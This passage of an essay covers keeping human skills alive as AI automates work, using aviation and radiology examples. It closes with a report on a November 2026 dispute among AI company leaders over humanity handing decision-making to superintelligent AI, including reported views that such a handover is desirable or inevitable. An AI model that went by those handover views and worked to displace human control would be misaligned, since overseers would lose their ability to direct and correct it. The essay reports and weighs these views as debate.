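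Now suppose there are twenty such firms and a failure would cost each of them $10 million. Practice is worth only $200,000 a year to each firm, so none will pay $1 million for it alone. But one shared team that could serve all twenty would be worth $4 million a year. If the team cost $1 million, each firm could pay $50,000 for protection worth $200,000. Some firms might refuse to pay and hope for a rescue anyway, so the team would have to turn non-members away, or a regulator would have to make every firm contribute.

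Firms that rent the same model from the same supplier will probably lose it on the same day, so the team may have to be large enough to serve all twenty firms at once. A team that could rescue only one firm a year would be worth $200,000 a year if all the firms failed together. If their failures were unrelated, it would be worth about $3.3 million a year, because at least one firm would need help in about 33% of years.

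The firms are also unlikely to know that the failure rate is 2%. If a machine has run for ten years without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% a year (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, practice would be worth its cost if it prevented a loss of more than about $4 million. A cheap second program would make practice harder to justify. If the failure rate were 2% and the program could cover four failures out of five, the firm would need its staff in only 0.4% of years, and practice would be worth its cost only if it prevented a loss of more than $250 million.

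A firm that does this calculation correctly may still practise too little, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose a failure would cost the firm $10 million and its customers $60 million, and practice costs $1 million a year and prevents an average loss of $1.4 million a year. The firm saves only $200,000 of that, so it will not pay for the practice unless a law or a contract requires it to.

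### Bargaining power, new knowledge and responsibility

A skill can save money even if nobody uses it. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million a year for software that reads its scans, and its own radiologists could do the work for $5 million. The supplier cannot charge more than $5 million for long, because the hospital would go back to its radiologists. Once they have retired, the supplier can raise the price almost to the point where the hospital would close the department. A rival supplier would keep the price down just as well and probably more cheaply, so bargaining power is a good reason to keep a skill mainly where one company dominates the market.

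Some skills also produce knowledge that machines need or cannot yet find. Biologists lost little when they stopped aligning protein sequences by hand, but if they stopped determining protein structures by experiment, nobody could properly test the next prediction program. Such work mostly benefits people other than those who do it, so public funders usually have to pay for it. In mathematics, AI now finds proofs that specialists had sought for decades, so discovery is a weaker reason to keep human skill than it used to be, although people may still want to understand the results.

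Responsibility requires less skill than it might seem if it only means paying compensation. An airline can compensate passengers after an engine failure even though none of its employees could build an engine. People need more skill if they are responsible for making or correcting a decision. In its guidance, the FAA holds pilots responsible for the aircraft's path at all times and expects each of them to be fully capable of flying it by hand. A hospital that holds a radiologist responsible for reports she could not have written is blaming her for errors she could not have prevented. If the hospital won't pay to maintain her skill, making the software's supplier responsible for the reports would be fairer.

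### The worth of deciding for oneself

People still play Go because they enjoy it, and better programs give them no reason to stop. Krook argues more broadly that autonomy, the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, is so important that no reward could make up for losing it. Krook points out that American slave owners defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. Almost everyone now rejects that defence, and would even if some slaves had been content. Krook fears that a well-meaning AI would place humanity under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for a person who cannot. People would then have to choose between making worse decisions and submitting to the AI.

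The comparison with slavery supports the idea that comfort does not make up for being in someone else's power. But unlike a slave, who could not leave, a driver can switch off her navigation app. If people can go back to making a decision themselves, delegating it leaves them in charge of their lives and may give them more time for what they care about. They lose that option if they can no longer decide without the machine. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep the general ability to weigh choices and set one's own aims, but not to keep every particular skill.

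It also seems that some benefits could compensate for lost autonomy. Patients give up all control under an anaesthetic so that a surgeon can remove a tumour, though they expect to regain control within hours. Most people would probably accept some permanent loss of control over small matters in exchange for a cure.

### Ways to keep people in practice

Airlines have been trying the longest to keep people skilled at work that machines normally do. In 2013 Europe's aviation regulator encouraged them to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights (EASA (2013)). The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advised airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically when conditions permit. The guidance is not binding, but US rules require airlines to train pilots to perform certain manoeuvres by hand, such as recovering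 from a stall and flying without reliable speed readings.

There is some evidence that regular practice helps pilots maintain their flying skills. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's simulator study, recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience once a pilot had flown a few thousand hours. RASG-PA also cites a 2011 master's thesis by Antonio Puentes, which reported that after a break, five minutes of practice restored flying skill to as much as 75% of proficiency. If that is right, pilots could maintain the skill with little practice, but they would need to do it in advance, because a pilot whose autopilot disconnects near the ground does not have five minutes to practise.

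Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. In 2020 it proposed surveying airlines to learn how far they had followed its advice, because it had found no other source for that information. The best test would be whether airlines that encourage manual flying have fewer accidents, but fatal accidents are so rare that the comparison could take decades.

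Even a sensible policy on manual flying can fail if pilots are afraid to use it. Airlines monitor flight data for unusual speeds and angles, which are more common when pilots fly by hand. RASG-PA therefore advises airlines to tolerate more variation while pilots practise and to reassure pilots that they won't be punished. In a survey by the International Air Transport Association, 62% of respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did not support manual flying without limitations. Some limitations are reasonable, since flying by hand in a storm or when tired adds to the risk.

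Unaided work may do less to preserve skills in other professions. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell during months when they performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused that fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. A hospital therefore has to check whether its doctors are still good at the task, not just count the hours they spend on it.

Testing people without AI can show whether they still have a skill, provided they cannot prepare for the exact test. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their real skill. It recommends unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. The equivalent for a radiologist would be an unannounced set of scans with known answers.

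However, a small test can't reliably show whether one radiologist's skill has declined. In a test with 30 cancers, a radiologist who catches 90% of cancers will miss three on average, but could easily miss none or six by luck. One whose detection rate has fallen to 80% will miss six on average. If ten radiologists each take the test, a department at 90% will miss about 30 out of 300 and a department at 80% will miss about 60, a difference too large to put down to luck. The hospital should therefore use the test to judge the department as a whole before using it to judge individual radiologists.

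Another remedy is to use AI tools that guide people instead of giving them answers, which Rosen (2026) reports in *Is AI making us dumber?* may help people keep their skills. The Turkish school experiment supports this for beginners, since the tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by the open chatbot. It is less clear whether hints also preserve experts' skills, because experts need to practise what they already know. Hints also slow experts down, so a hospital that bought software to save time has little reason to choose a version that makes its radiologists work out the answer.

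Reserve teams are the most expensive option and have the least direct evidence. Suppose twenty hospitals each use software to read 200 scans a day and share a reserve of ten radiologists, who can each read 60 a day. If the software fails everywhere, the team can read 600 of the 4,000 daily scans, or 15%. That might cover the emergencies, but the other patients would have to wait. The radiologists also need regular work, or they will lose their skill. On ordinary days, they could re-read a sample of the scans the software has already read, without seeing its reports. This would keep them in practice and give the hospitals an audit they need anyway.

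For most organisations, unannounced tests are probably the best place to start. They cost little, and without them nobody can tell whether the more expensive remedies are needed or whether they work.

### The November 2026 dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies disagreed publicly over whether people should hand much larger decisions than these to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. On November 25 Mills reported in the news site Axios that people at Anthropic commonly believed humans should "surrender some decision-making power" to such systems. People familiar with the company's internal discussions said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei,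 had often advocated human control in public, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills quoted two of Anthropic's rivals, who opposed the idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

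The article also listed some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, he said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" once society had time to adapt. He said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people, perhaps according to human values. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

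Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and wrote that people should not trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report, writes that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He said the Axios article had failed to distinguish clearly between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. Axios stood by its reporting.

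*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that handing over governance would be "a terrible idea". His view of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software was "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI in such work was "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

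The two sides were closer on governance than the headlines suggested. Castro reports that Altman, like Amodei, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". All of these companies sell AI that works increasingly on its own, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week earlier, so each had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

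Amodei's distinction makes sense in the clearest cases. People largely agree on what a car journey is for, so crash rates and travel times can show that a machine drives better. But they disagree about what a government should achieve, and many value having a say as well as getting good results. Even if a machine made good decisions, letting it decide everything would leave people without a say, so it could not be better at everything government is for.

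Many decisions fall between driving and governing, though. An AI that ranks patients for donor kidneys is completing a task, but somebody has to make the political choice between saving the most years of life and giving every patient an equal chance. People could keep that choice by setting the rule themselves and letting the AI apply it. This gets harder as the AI takes on more tasks. A ministry could hand over one task at a time, first its forecasts, then its casework and then the drafting of its laws, until the minister only signed what the AI wrote. To stop before that point, the ministry would need staff who could still write an alternative to the AI's draft.

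Commentators disagreed about whether Amodei had ruled out a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable and found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover could reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI. He thought every alternative to a handover was worse, except not building such systems.

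Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. He said in a lecture that people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not a belief that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option. This expectation could help bring the handover about, because organisations that expect to lose control anyway have little reason to pay for the skills they would need to keep it.
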